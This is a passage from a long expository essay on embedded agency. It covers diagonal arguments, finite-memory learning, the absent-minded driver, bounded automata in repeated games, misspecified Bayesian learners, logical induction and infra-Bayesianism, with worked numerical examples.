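If the original program outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the first four answers are yes, no, yes, yes. The new program outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ..., which adds up to 0.7. It needs two coin tosses on average. A program that already gave an action every time keeps the same policy, and programs that sometimes failed to give an action now have a policy too.

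The list also solves the stronger problem, and Garrabrant notes that reflective oracles already allow a true FairBot. Researchers have also used them on the grain-of-truth problem, which concerns learners that must treat one another as possible. However, no ordinary computer can implement a reflective oracle. The proof that one exists also relies on a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem, whereas Garrabrant hoped that a solution would give a new proof of Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's.

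*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) gives such a proof in a mathematical universe with a weaker logic. A statement there need not be either true or false, and an infinite series of choices isn't always possible. In this universe, a single infinite list contains every infinite sequence of numbers from [0,1]. If we read the k-th number in sequence n as the probability that agent n shares with agent k, every policy belongs to an agent on the list. Brouwer's theorem then follows directly from Lawvere's.

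Cantor's second method for finding a real number missing from a list fails there. It chooses an interval that avoids the first number on the list, then a smaller interval inside it that avoids the second, and so on. Sometimes either of two intervals would do, and a program's choice may depend on which approximations to the listed number it receives, so the same list can lead to different missing numbers. The construction starts from a list that Joseph Miller discovered. This list already contains every number that a program can compute from it, provided the result is the same however the list is presented.

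The reversal still works for two actions because it involves no such choice. Even in Bauer and Hanson's universe, no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s.

### Kaplan's paradox

Diagonal arguments also create a problem for philosophers who use possible worlds to define what people think. On a common view, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. David Kaplan's *A Problem in Possible World Semantics* (1995) combines this view with the natural assumption that, for every proposition, there is a possible world in which a certain person, at a certain time, is thinking that proposition and nothing else. The assumption requires at least as many worlds as propositions. But propositions are sets of worlds, so by Cantor's theorem there are more propositions than worlds, however many worlds there are. For example, with three worlds there are eight propositions,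 so at least five cannot be the person's only thought at that time.

The diagonal argument proves that, even with unlimited memory, there is a proposition a person cannot have as her only thought. Let D be the proposition that she has exactly one thought and that it is false. Suppose D is her only thought in some world. If D is true there, her only thought is false, so D is false. If D is false there, she has exactly one thought and it is false, so D is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so D cannot be her only thought in any world.

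David Lewis, who knew of the argument before Kaplan published it, rejected the assumption in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). He held that most sets of worlds are not the content of any possible thought, because a thought's content depends on its role in guiding what a person does, and most sets are too irregular to have such a role. The difficulty for this reply is that D isn't irregular, since it can be stated in a short, ordinary sentence, "My only thought is false." A simpler reason to reject the assumption for bounded thinkers is that a person with S possible states of mind can have at most S different thoughts as her only thought.

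Another reply, which Kaplan discussed, revives Bertrand Russell's division of propositions into levels. A proposition about all thoughts of one level belongs to the next level up, so D is not among the thoughts it is about and the contradiction disappears. But then no proposition can be about all propositions at once, which rules out many generalisations that seem harmless. Giving up possible worlds would not be enough, because Arthur Prior derived a closely related result in 1961 using only a logic of propositions.

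### Beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists face a similar problem when they model what players believe about each other. In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006), Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler showed that this situation is impossible: Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Here, a player's *assumption* is their strongest belief about the other player, from which all their other beliefs about that player follow.

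For each of Ann's belief states x, let A(x) be the set of Bob's states that she considers possible. For each of Bob's states y, let B(y) be the set of Ann's states that he considers possible. Neither set is ever empty. In state y, Bob assumes that Ann's state is in B(y). Let D be the set of Ann's states in which she believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. A state x is in D exactly when x lies outside B(y) for every y in A(x).

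Suppose Ann has a state x₀ in which she believes that Bob assumes D. Then B(y) = D for every y in A(x₀). By the definition of D, x₀ is in D exactly when it is not, which is a contradiction. The full theorem also covers models in which D is empty.

A counting argument rules out any model in which the players can assume every set of each other's states. Brandenburger and Keisler required only that the players can assume every set they can describe in a basic logical language. Counting does not rule this out, because such a language has only as many sentences as there are whole numbers, and an infinite model has enough states for all of them. They proved that no model meets even this weaker requirement. They interpret this to mean that there are statements the players can think about but cannot assume.

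Weakening the language can avoid the gap. Brandenburger and Keisler found models without gaps for languages that lack negation, in which nobody can say that an assumption is wrong. This is a considerable restriction, because players in real games talk about each other's mistakes.

A more common approach replaces assumptions with probabilities. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir built such a model in 1985. It contains every consistent hierarchy of probabilities about the game, about the other players' probabilities, and so on without end. The model avoids the contradiction because it doesn't require a player who assumes exactly D. It has infinitely many states, so a bounded player could be in only some of them.

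## Which possibilities a small memory should merge

A bounded agent must end up in the same state after some different histories, but many of these collisions do no harm. For example, the device that switches off the light when a room is empty can merge "one person entered" with "two people entered and one left", because both leave one person in the room. The device loses nothing by merging them if what people do next depends only on how many are inside. Confusing three people with eight, as in the earlier example, is harmful because the device then can't tell when the room is empty.

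### When a merger is free

Two histories are *predictively equivalent* if, whatever the agent does from then on, both give the same probabilities for everything it will observe, including rewards.

An agent can merge such histories without losing expected reward. Any plan has the same expected reward after either history, so a plan that is best after one is also best after the other. The histories stay equivalent if the same action and observation follow both, because any difference between the futures of the longer histories would already have been a difference between the futures of the shorter ones. The agent can therefore update its state without knowing which of the merged histories occurred. With one state for each class of equivalent histories, it can do as well as an agent that remembers everything.

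Sometimes even fewer states are enough. A thermostat that controls only a heater can merge comfortable and overheated rooms, although their futures differ. According to Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the smallest automaton that carries out a deterministic policy has one state for each different way the policy can continue. For example, *tit-for-tat*, a strategy for repeated games, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. At any point in the game, it can continue in only two ways, one starting with cooperation and the other with defection, so it needs only two states. The pigeonhole limit therefore lowers a deterministic agent's performance only if every best policy has more continuations than the agent has states.

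The number of states an agent needs can fall as it learns. Abel and colleagues propose that an agent's behaviour has converged when the minimum number of states needed to produce its future behaviour can no longer decrease. For example, an agent might try ten buttons once each and then press the best one forever. During the trials, it needs states to record which buttons it has tried and how they compared. Once it has settled on a button, one state is enough to produce the rest of its behaviour.

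### Telling two coins apart

Suppose an agent watches the tosses of a coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with both equally likely at the start, and must say which coin it is. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible histories but only 11 possible surpluses, and the agent can merge histories with the same surplus without losing any information about which coin it is. But the surplus has no maximum, so as the tosses continue, any finite agent must eventually merge surpluses that justify different degrees of confidence.

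Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, calculated the cost of this. They considered machines with m states and a fixed rule that chooses the next state from the present state and the latest observation, possibly at random. The machine's guess depends only on its state. The lowest possible long-run probability of a wrong guess is

P* = [2√(π₀π₁γ^(m−1)) − 1] / (γ^(m−1) − 1)

π₀ and π₁ are the initial probabilities of the two hypotheses. γ measures how informative a single observation can be. It is the highest ratio between an observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses, divided by the lowest such ratio. (The formula applies if γ^(m−1) is at least as large as the initial odds in favour of the likelier hypothesis.)

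For our coins, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for heads and 0.4/0.6 = 1/1.5 for tails, so γ = 2.25. With π₀ = π₁ = 1/2, the numerator is 1.5^(m−1) − 1. The denominator is the same quantity multiplied by 1.5^(m−1) + 1, so the formula simplifies to

P* = 1 / (1 + 1.5^(m−1))

This is 0.40 for two states, 0.165 for five and 0.025 for ten, however many tosses the machine sees. An observer who counts every toss and goes with the majority is wrong about 2% of the time after 100 tosses, and that error falls towards zero with more tosses.

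We can derive the limit by ordering the states by how strongly they favour the 60% coin. In the long run, the machine must move up past any point in this order as often as it moves down. A toss that triggers a move in either direction is at most 1.5 times as likely with one coin as with the other. Each state can therefore favour the 60% coin by a factor of at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 more than the state below it. Five states have four such steps, so the top and bottom states can differ by a factor of at most 2.25⁴, or about 25.6. If the machine is wrong with probability e for both coins, ((1 − e)/e)² can be at most 25.6, so e is at least 0.165.

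### Why chance saves memory

A simple machine for this task moves up one state for heads and down one for tails, and stays where it is if the move would take it past either end. With five states, this counter is wrong 27.5% of the time. A few unlucky tosses can move it from the correct end of the row to the wrong half.

We can improve the machine by making its end states hard to leave. Suppose that whenever a toss would take it out of an end state, it leaves with a probability of 1/100. It then spends nearly all of its time at the two ends, and is 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06 times as likely to be at the right end as at the wrong one. This reduces the error to 16.7%, and smaller probabilities of leaving bring it closer to the limit of 16.5%. But if the probability were zero, the machine would stay at whichever end it reached first, and starting from the middle it would be wrong 31% of the time. This explains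 why, in general, no machine reaches Hellman and Cover's limit, although some come as close as we like.

| States | Error of the simple counter | Lowest possible long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.275 | 0.165 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.025 |

With two states, the simple counter stores only the last toss, and randomness can't improve on it. With more states, the random choice replaces a second counter. A deterministic machine that waited for a hundred contrary tosses before leaving an end state would need extra states to count them.

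There is no limit to how much memory randomization can save. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any m, there are problems in which every deterministic m-state machine does hardly better than guessing, while a two-state machine that uses chance is almost always right.

A leak detector shows how this can happen. Suppose it clicks in one second out of 100 if a pipe is leaking and in one out of 10,000 if it isn't, and that a leak is as likely as not. An alarm that turns on at every click, and turns off with probability 1/1,000 in each quiet second, is right about 91% of the time. If the pipe is leaking, another click usually comes before the alarm turns off. No deterministic two-state alarm is right more than 51% of the time, because nearly every second is quiet in both cases and the alarm cannot count quiet seconds.

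Choosing an encoding at random did not help in the counting proof, but these machines make a new random choice at each step. The randomness must come from outside the m states, because a pseudo-random number generator needs memory to store its place in the sequence.

The requirement that the update rule stay fixed also matters. *A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter* (1975) describes an eight-state memory that can determine whether a coin's probability of heads is rational. With probability one, it makes only finitely many mistakes, unless the probability of heads belongs to a negligible set of irrational values. But its update rule depends on the number of tosses so far, so it needs a clock that can count without end. A machine that includes this clock has infinitely many states.

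A small memory's error rate also depends on how similar the possibilities are. For the 60% and 40% coins, 36 states are enough to reduce the error rate below one in a million. If the coins instead land heads 51% and 49% of the time, a ten-state machine is wrong at least 41% of the time.

### The absent-minded driver

Lacking one bit of memory can greatly worsen an agent's result, even in a problem with only two decisions. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who has to take the second exit from the highway to get home. Getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, he won't remember whether he has already passed one, and he has no external memory aid.

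If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. Deciding between these plans by tossing a coin in the bar gives an average of only 1/2. But he can also make a new random choice at each exit. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The maximum is 4/3, at p = 2/3. If he could remember one bit, whether he has passed an exit, he would get 4. The collision therefore reduces his best possible payoff by two thirds.

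Chance helps because the driver meets both merged situations on the same trip. Piccione and Rubinstein show that if this can't happen, some deterministic plan is at least as good as any random one. The coin machines benefit from chance in the same way, because they keep returning to the same states.

Telling the exits apart would help the driver even if he didn't know their order. Suppose one exit has a petrol station, and that exit is equally likely to be the first or the second. If he plans to leave there, he is equally likely to get home or end up in the bad area, for an average payoff of 2.

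### Should the driver change his mind at the exit?

The example became famous because the best plan seems wrong as soon as the driver tries to carry it out. Suppose he can't randomise and has planned to continue. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now would be worth either 0 or 4, an average of 2, which is better than the 1 he expects from his plan. Yet he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach an exit. And if he decides to leave, he should conclude that he would have left at the first exit too, so he must be at the first exit now and should continue.

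The conflict remains if he can randomise. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so on reaching an exit he should think it is the first with probability 0.6. Suppose he now chooses a new probability p of continuing, both here and at any later exit. His expected payoff is

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(p + 4(1 − p)) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, so he would want to continue half as often as he had planned.

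In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is a paradox. They hold that the driver controls only what he does at his current exit and should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If he leaves now, he expects 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues and this is the second exit, he gets 1. If he continues and this is the first, he expects 2, because at the next exit he will continue with probability 2/3 and leave with probability 1/3. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 on average. The two options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

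In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein report that most of the published responses also supported leaving with probability 1/3, though for different reasons. Another approach assumes that the driver's current decision will also govern his later ones. The only plan he would then never want to change is to leave with probability 5/9. From the bar, however, that plan is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein see no compelling reason to exclude this approach, because if the driver changes his mind at one exit, he may well do the same in identical circumstances at the next. Similarly, Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* says that the two decisions are correlated because of his imperfect memory.

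The dispute doesn't change how much the missing bit lowers the expected payoff. Of the plans that can be made at the bar, only leaving with probability 1/3 achieves the maximum expected payoff of 4/3. A machine with that probability built in would never have to reconsider its plan.

### Requisite variety

A controller can also merge situations by responding to them in the same way. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out a limit on such controllers, the *law of requisite variety*. If a controller has three responses to nine possible disturbances, at least three different outcomes remain possible.

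Suppose a controller has three possible responses to nine disturbances, and that for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The controller must use at least one response for three or more disturbances, and those disturbances produce at least three outcomes. In bits, the variety of outcomes is at least log₂ 9 − log₂ 3 = log₂ 3, or about 1.6. This bound is an example of Ashby's law of requisite variety, which assumes that the controller can respond to each disturbance separately. A controller with only three states, each of which determines a response, has at most three responses.

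For example, suppose the weather changes a room's temperature by a whole number of degrees from −4 to +4, and a controller can add a correction of +3, 0 or −3. It can treat −4, −3 and −2 alike by adding +3, treat −1, 0 and +1 alike by adding 0, and treat +2, +3 and +4 alike by adding −3. The room is then always within one degree of the target, with three possible outcomes, the fewest that three corrections allow.

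Another controller might merge −4 with −1 and +2, −3 with 0 and +3, and −2 with +1 and +4, and apply corrections of +1, 0 and −1 respectively. It also leaves only three outcomes, but these are −3, 0 and +3 degrees, so the room can end up three degrees too cold or too warm. Both controllers satisfy Ashby's law equally well, because the law limits how few outcomes can remain, not how bad they are.

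The law doesn't apply if one response can cancel several disturbances. Closing a window keeps out rain, hail and snow, so a controller can use that response for all three without doing any worse.

### Players who cannot count the rounds

When several agents interact, a collision can benefit all of them. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

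Playing a known number of rounds doesn't lead players with unlimited memory to cooperate. Neither has any reason to cooperate in the last round. Since they will defect then whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and so on back to the first. In every equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone), both defect throughout.

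Now suppose both players are finite automata with at least two but fewer than ten states, and they play ten rounds. If both use tit-for-tat, each gets 30 points. One player can do better only by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, which earns 31. Defecting earlier gains one point immediately but loses at least two in later rounds, because the partner retaliates.

The profitable deviation, defecting only in the last round, needs ten states, one for each round. While the partner cooperates, a player's automaton receives the same input every round, so if it returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would keep repeating the same states and never defect. With fewer than ten states, neither player can gain by deviating from tit-for-tat. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides, gives this result for any number of rounds n and automata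 with at least two but fewer than n states.

Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, found that players can cooperate almost completely even when they have enough states to count the rounds. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both automata have between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ states, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff for full cooperation. With k = 10, a player could have far more states than there are rounds.

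The Illinois slides explain how this can work, following a construction by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis. Each player starts with a sequence of moves that serves as a "business card". The players then cooperate, but from time to time each must prove that it remembers both cards by playing a sequence that combines them. Any mistake leads to permanent defection. Remembering the cards takes up the states that a player could otherwise use to count the rounds and defect at the end.

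This works only up to a certain amount of memory. According to Neyman, if the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds at a fast enough rate, the game has the same equilibrium payoffs as with unlimited memory. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means constant defection.

Below that limit, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that in long two-player games, under similar limits on memory, almost every achievable pair of average payoffs can occur in an equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what they could secure alone. Constant defection is still one of these equilibria. The tit-for-tat equilibrium is also fragile if players even slightly prefer to use fewer states. A player whose partner uses tit-for-tat could save a state by always cooperating, and the partner would then do better by always defecting.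 Since people can easily count to ten, a shortage of states can't by itself explain why they often cooperate in short experimental games.

When the players' interests are directly opposed, a small memory is often only a mild weakness. In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. A player with n states can repeat a random sequence of n choices. A result by Elchanan Ben-Porath, which Neyman describes, implies that an opponent gains almost nothing in the long run from having more states, unless their number grows exponentially with n. An opponent with somewhat more than 2ⁿ states can work out the sequence and win nearly every round. A player with 30 states would therefore be safe against an opponent with thousands of states but not against one with many billions.

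### Who chooses the mergers

These models all limit the agent's states or responses and then assume that someone chooses the best way to use them. Hellman and Cover's designer knows the biases of both coins before choosing the machine's rule. The driver makes his plan in the bar, where he knows the whole route. The engineer who chooses the corrections for the room knows every possible disturbance. In the repeated games, the limit applies to the automaton and not to the player who selects it. *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996) describes the players as rational agents who submit automata of limited size to play for them.

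Mor and colleagues cite a result by Papadimitriou that designing the best automaton becomes harder as the limit on its number of states gets tighter. An agent without a designer would have to solve this problem itself while also learning how its world works.

Mor and colleagues show how slow that learning can be. One of their automata cooperates as long as its partner makes the expected moves. Otherwise, it enters a chain of punishing states that the partner can leave only by playing a secret sequence. If the sequence has 30 moves, there are 2³⁰ possibilities, or about a billion, and the learner finds out little from a wrong attempt. If the learner can assume that the automaton has the simplest structure that supports a given pair of payoffs, at most about 5 million possibilities remain for automata of up to 60 states.

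Learning which histories to merge may also take more memory than merging them. The two-state leak alarm works well because its designer chose a probability of going off that lies between the two click rates. To find a suitable value on its own, the alarm would have to compare how often the detector clicks with and without a leak. That would take a record of thousands of seconds, but both of the alarm's states are already in use. If the click rates changed over time, the alarm would have to keep learning, a problem known as continual learning.

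## What happens to belief and learning when the true world does not fit

Hellman and Cover's machines can tell a 60% coin from a 40% coin because their designer knew the coin was one of the two. A learner without such a designer needs its own list of hypotheses. A *Bayesian* learner starts by giving each hypothesis a probability, called its *prior*. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's current probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the results to add up to one. Most proofs that such a learner will find the truth assume *realizability*, meaning that the true world is among the learner's hypotheses and has a prior above zero.

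An embedded agent cannot count on realizability, which requires one of its hypotheses to give the right probabilities for what it will observe. Suppose a coin may have any of 2,000 different biases. An agent with 1,024 states can give at most 1,024 different probabilities for heads, so for at least 976 of the biases it will never give the right one, however many tosses it sees. A hypothesis can meet the requirement without describing every atom of the coin, but a world much larger than the agent can still produce far more patterns of observations than the agent has states.

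Even without realizability, there is a limit to how much worse a Bayesian learner can predict than any one of its hypotheses. Suppose a forecaster loses log₂(1/p) bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability p. The learner gives any series of observations at least π(h) times the probability that hypothesis h gives it, where π(h) is the prior probability of h. Its total loss is therefore at most log₂(1/π(h)) bits higher than that of h. With 1,024 hypotheses of equal prior probability, the learner's total loss is never more than ten bits higher than that of the best hypothesis, even if all of them are false. MIRI compares this to dividing one's trust among experts and gradually shifting it to those who predict best.

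The same reasoning applies to AIXI. A 100-bit program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so AIXI's predictions are at most 100 bits worse than that program's. For this reason, MIRI holds that AIXI does not need to assume the world is computable. But the guarantee covers only predictions, and the existing proofs that AIXI or its variants act well all assume realizability.

### A fair coin that is not on the list

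Suppose a Bayesian learner considers only the 60% coin and the 40% coin, with equal prior probabilities, and the actual coin is fair. As before, each toss multiplies or divides the odds in favour of the 60% coin by 1.5. The log odds therefore go up or down by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 with equal probability, in a random walk that nothing pulls back towards zero.

After n tosses, the surplus of heads or tails is typically about √n, so the odds become more and more extreme.

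| Tosses | Typical surplus | Odds at that surplus | Chance that the learner is over 90% sure of one coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 58 to 1 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10¹⁷⁶ to 1 | 99.6% |

With probability one, a random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often and goes beyond every limit in both directions. So the learner becomes practically certain that the coin favours heads, later becomes practically certain that it favours tails, and keeps switching forever, though less and less often.

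After 10,000 tosses, the learner's total log loss is on average about 270 bits higher than that of a forecaster who always says 50%. As guaranteed, it is still at most one bit higher than the loss of the better of its two hypotheses.

The error also affects the learner's choices. Suppose that on each toss it can bet on either side, winning 9 if it is right and losing 10 if it is wrong. When it is sure of the 60% coin, it bets on heads and expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 10 = 1.4 per toss. In fact it loses 0.5 per toss on average. It never learns from its losses to stop betting, because neither of its hypotheses allows for a coin on which both bets are bad.

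Adding the fair coin to the list would solve the problem, since the learner's confidence in it would approach certainty. Beliefs can also settle when the truth is missing from the list. If the coin landed heads 55% of the time, the learner would settle on the 60% coin, the closer of its two hypotheses, and overestimate the chance of heads forever.

### Agents that model one another

Realizability is harder to achieve when the world contains other learners. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players of an infinitely repeated game who each start with a prior over the others' strategies. A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives the others' true strategies a positive probability. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth and each player plays the best response to its own beliefs, play approaches an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can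 gain more than a small amount ε by deviating alone.

A grain of truth is hard to secure because each player's best response depends on which strategies it considers possible, and the other players must have considered that response too. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which this condition holds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect forever", including the one that never defects first. The best response to any prior over these strategies is also of this form. The players therefore have a grain of truth, and they eventually either cooperate forever or defect forever.

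Adding tit-for-tat to the list breaks this. Suppose a player has defected because it expected the other to defect soon. If the other player uses tit-for-tat, cooperating once would restore cooperation between them. With the payoffs used earlier, the player would lose one point and then gain two in every later round, so cooperating may well be worth trying. But the original strategies never return to cooperation, and tit-for-tat never defects first, so the best response is now missing from the list. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about.

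In some games, assuming that the players understand each other can lead to a contradiction. MIRI's example is rock-paper-scissors between players who both try to win and can predict each other better than chance. Mixed strategies avoid the contradiction, but telling the players in advance what the equilibrium is doesn't explain how they could learn it.

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that consult them. Their class contains every strategy that a program with access to such an oracle can compute. This includes every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of priors over the class. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that a Bayesian agent of this kind has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other, equally powerful Bayesian agents.

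The solution assumes that all the agents consult the same oracle, that the game is computable, and that each agent can calculate all the consequences of its beliefs. A program can produce approximations that converge on the oracle's answers, but it can never compute how close they are.

Even a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good behaviour in an unknown environment. If an agent believes an action could cause permanent harm, it may never try it, and so never discover that the belief was wrong. Leike and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. If all the agents do this, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

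Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) report in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, did not fully correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned Bayesian players in a known game. They provide a solution in the new paper. They also note that the vast majority of strategies aren't computable in any reasonable sense, so even this infinite class leaves most strategies out.

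This work removes the obstacle of self-reference, but agents are still limited by their size. As shown earlier, two-state thermostats can follow 148 different policies over three readings. Identifying which of these another thermostat is following takes eight bits, and a two-state thermostat can store only one. A finite agent therefore can't learn exactly which policy another agent of the same size is following unless it can rule out most of the possibilities in advance.

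### Logical induction

A learner that reasons about mathematics can also lack a true hypothesis. MIRI points out that, because of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A computable prior over mathematical statements therefore contains no correct hypothesis. If the learner updates such a prior on each theorem it proves, its beliefs swing wildly, much as they did with the fair coin.

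*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) replaces the list of hypotheses with a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. If the reasoner's probability for a sentence is 50%, anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently (in polynomial time) can earn unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

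For example, suppose the reasoner must price a new sentence every day, such as "the n-th digit of π is 7", where n is always too large for anyone to calculate the digit in time. If no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance, the prices must approach 10 cents. Otherwise, a trader could keep profiting by buying when the price was too low or selling when it was too high. The same kind of test would catch the learner with two coins. While it priced heads on a fair coin at 60 cents, a trader with no theory of the coin could gain an average of 10 cents per toss by selling to it every time.

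Garrabrant's longer paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), presents this as a weaker form of the traditional requirement that a rational person never accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose them money overall. A bounded reasoner can't meet the traditional requirement, because someone who has proved more theorems can always find such bets. The weaker one requires it to resist only strategies that are quick to compute.

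Logical induction is still subject to the counting limit. On any given day, the reasoner has priced only finitely many sentences. It prices more over time, so its memory is always finite but grows without limit. The guarantees hold only in the limit or after a very long time, so an agent with a fixed number of states cannot have them.

The method also takes an extreme amount of computation. Each day, the known algorithm considers more possible traders and searches by brute force for prices at which they would gain very little between them. *Logical Induction* states that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, has poor bounds on how fast it converges and doesn't choose which sentences to reason about. This last limitation matters most for an agent short of memory, because it has to choose which sentences to store.

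### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. An ordinary hypothesis must give a probability to every possible observation. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set.

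For the fair coin, a suitable hypothesis would be that the probability of heads is between 40% and 60% at every toss and may change between tosses. This is true of the fair coin, although it doesn't specify the exact probability. An agent with this hypothesis would refuse the bets that the Bayesian learner kept losing. The worst case for a bet on heads is a 40% chance of winning, which gives an expected payoff of 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 10 = −2.4, and the worst case for a bet on tails is the same.

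If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, betting on heads would gain 1.4 per toss on average, but an agent with only this hypothesis is too cautious to bet. It treats all coins between 40% and 60% the same, which is a collision. An agent could also keep narrower hypotheses and drop those that the tosses contradict, but each one takes up memory.

In the earlier world of twelve yes/no questions, a hypothesis that answers three and leaves nine open covers 2⁹ = 512 of the 4,096 possibilities. Eight such hypotheses, one for each combination of answers to the same three questions, cover all 4,096. One of the agent's hypotheses is therefore always true, and the agent needs only eight states to represent which one.

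There are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ sets of possibilities, so an agent with 1,024 states can still distinguish only a tiny fraction of them. Infra-Bayesianism offers a principled way to act after merging possibilities. If the true world satisfies a hypothesis on the list, the agent aims to do about as well as that hypothesis guarantees, provided it can recover from its early mistakes. The guarantee's usefulness depends on the worst case, so it may be too weak to be useful if the nine open questions include whether the house is on fire.

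### Choosing a program from outside

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, ask which small agent would do best, rather than what a small agent should believe. They start from two earlier ideas. Shane Legg's measure of intelligence scores an agent by its rewards across all computable environments, without counting the computation it needs. Under Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, the best agent is the best program that a given machine can run, but the machine is separate from the environment.

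Orseau and Ring first place the agent's code and memory in the environment, so the environment can read and change them. As a result, no agent does at least as well as every other in all environments, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code, gives it no reward and rewards all the others. Orseau and Ring then have the environment carry out the agent's computations too, so the agent can compute only as much as the environment's physics allows.

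Let h be the past contents of the agent's part of the world, π its next contents, and hπ the history that includes both. The value of a history is

V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) [γ u(hπ) + V(hπ)]

where the sum covers every possible π. ρ gives the probability of each next step in the world, u the utility of the resulting history and γ the weight of that moment in time. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those no longer than a chosen number of bits. Only the initial program has a length limit, since the agent may later grow if the environment lets it.

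Their example uses the Game of Life. The initial program is a small square of cells that contains a pattern called the agent's heart. The utility is 1 as long as the heart survives and 0 afterwards. *Gliders*, patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so the best square is the one that avoids them for longest. It may need to learn about its surroundings to do so.

Orseau and Ring accept the pigeonhole limit and choose what to omit by how it affects results. With a limit of 20 bits, there are about two million possible programs. Each leaves out or merges an enormous number of possibilities, and the formula selects the program for which this does the least damage. It selects a program that models itself only if the self-model improves results enough to justify the space it takes up. Orseau and Ring don't have to solve the problem of self-reference, because they only compare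 the programs' results.

But somebody has to make the comparison, and Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. The choice also depends on ρ, a description of how the whole universe behaves, and they admit that we have little insight into it. MIRI objects that the theory relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside, whereas embedded agents can't step outside the universe to decide how to think.

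### Theories for an evaluator outside the universe

In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, the blogger nostalgebraist extends this objection to most theories of rational belief. The argument, which first appeared as a comment on MIRI's essay, starts with a class S of strategies that an agent could carry out in practice. The theory recommends a rule R: search S for the strategies that do best on the evidence so far, and follow them. R usually lies outside S, because searching through all practical strategies is not itself practical.

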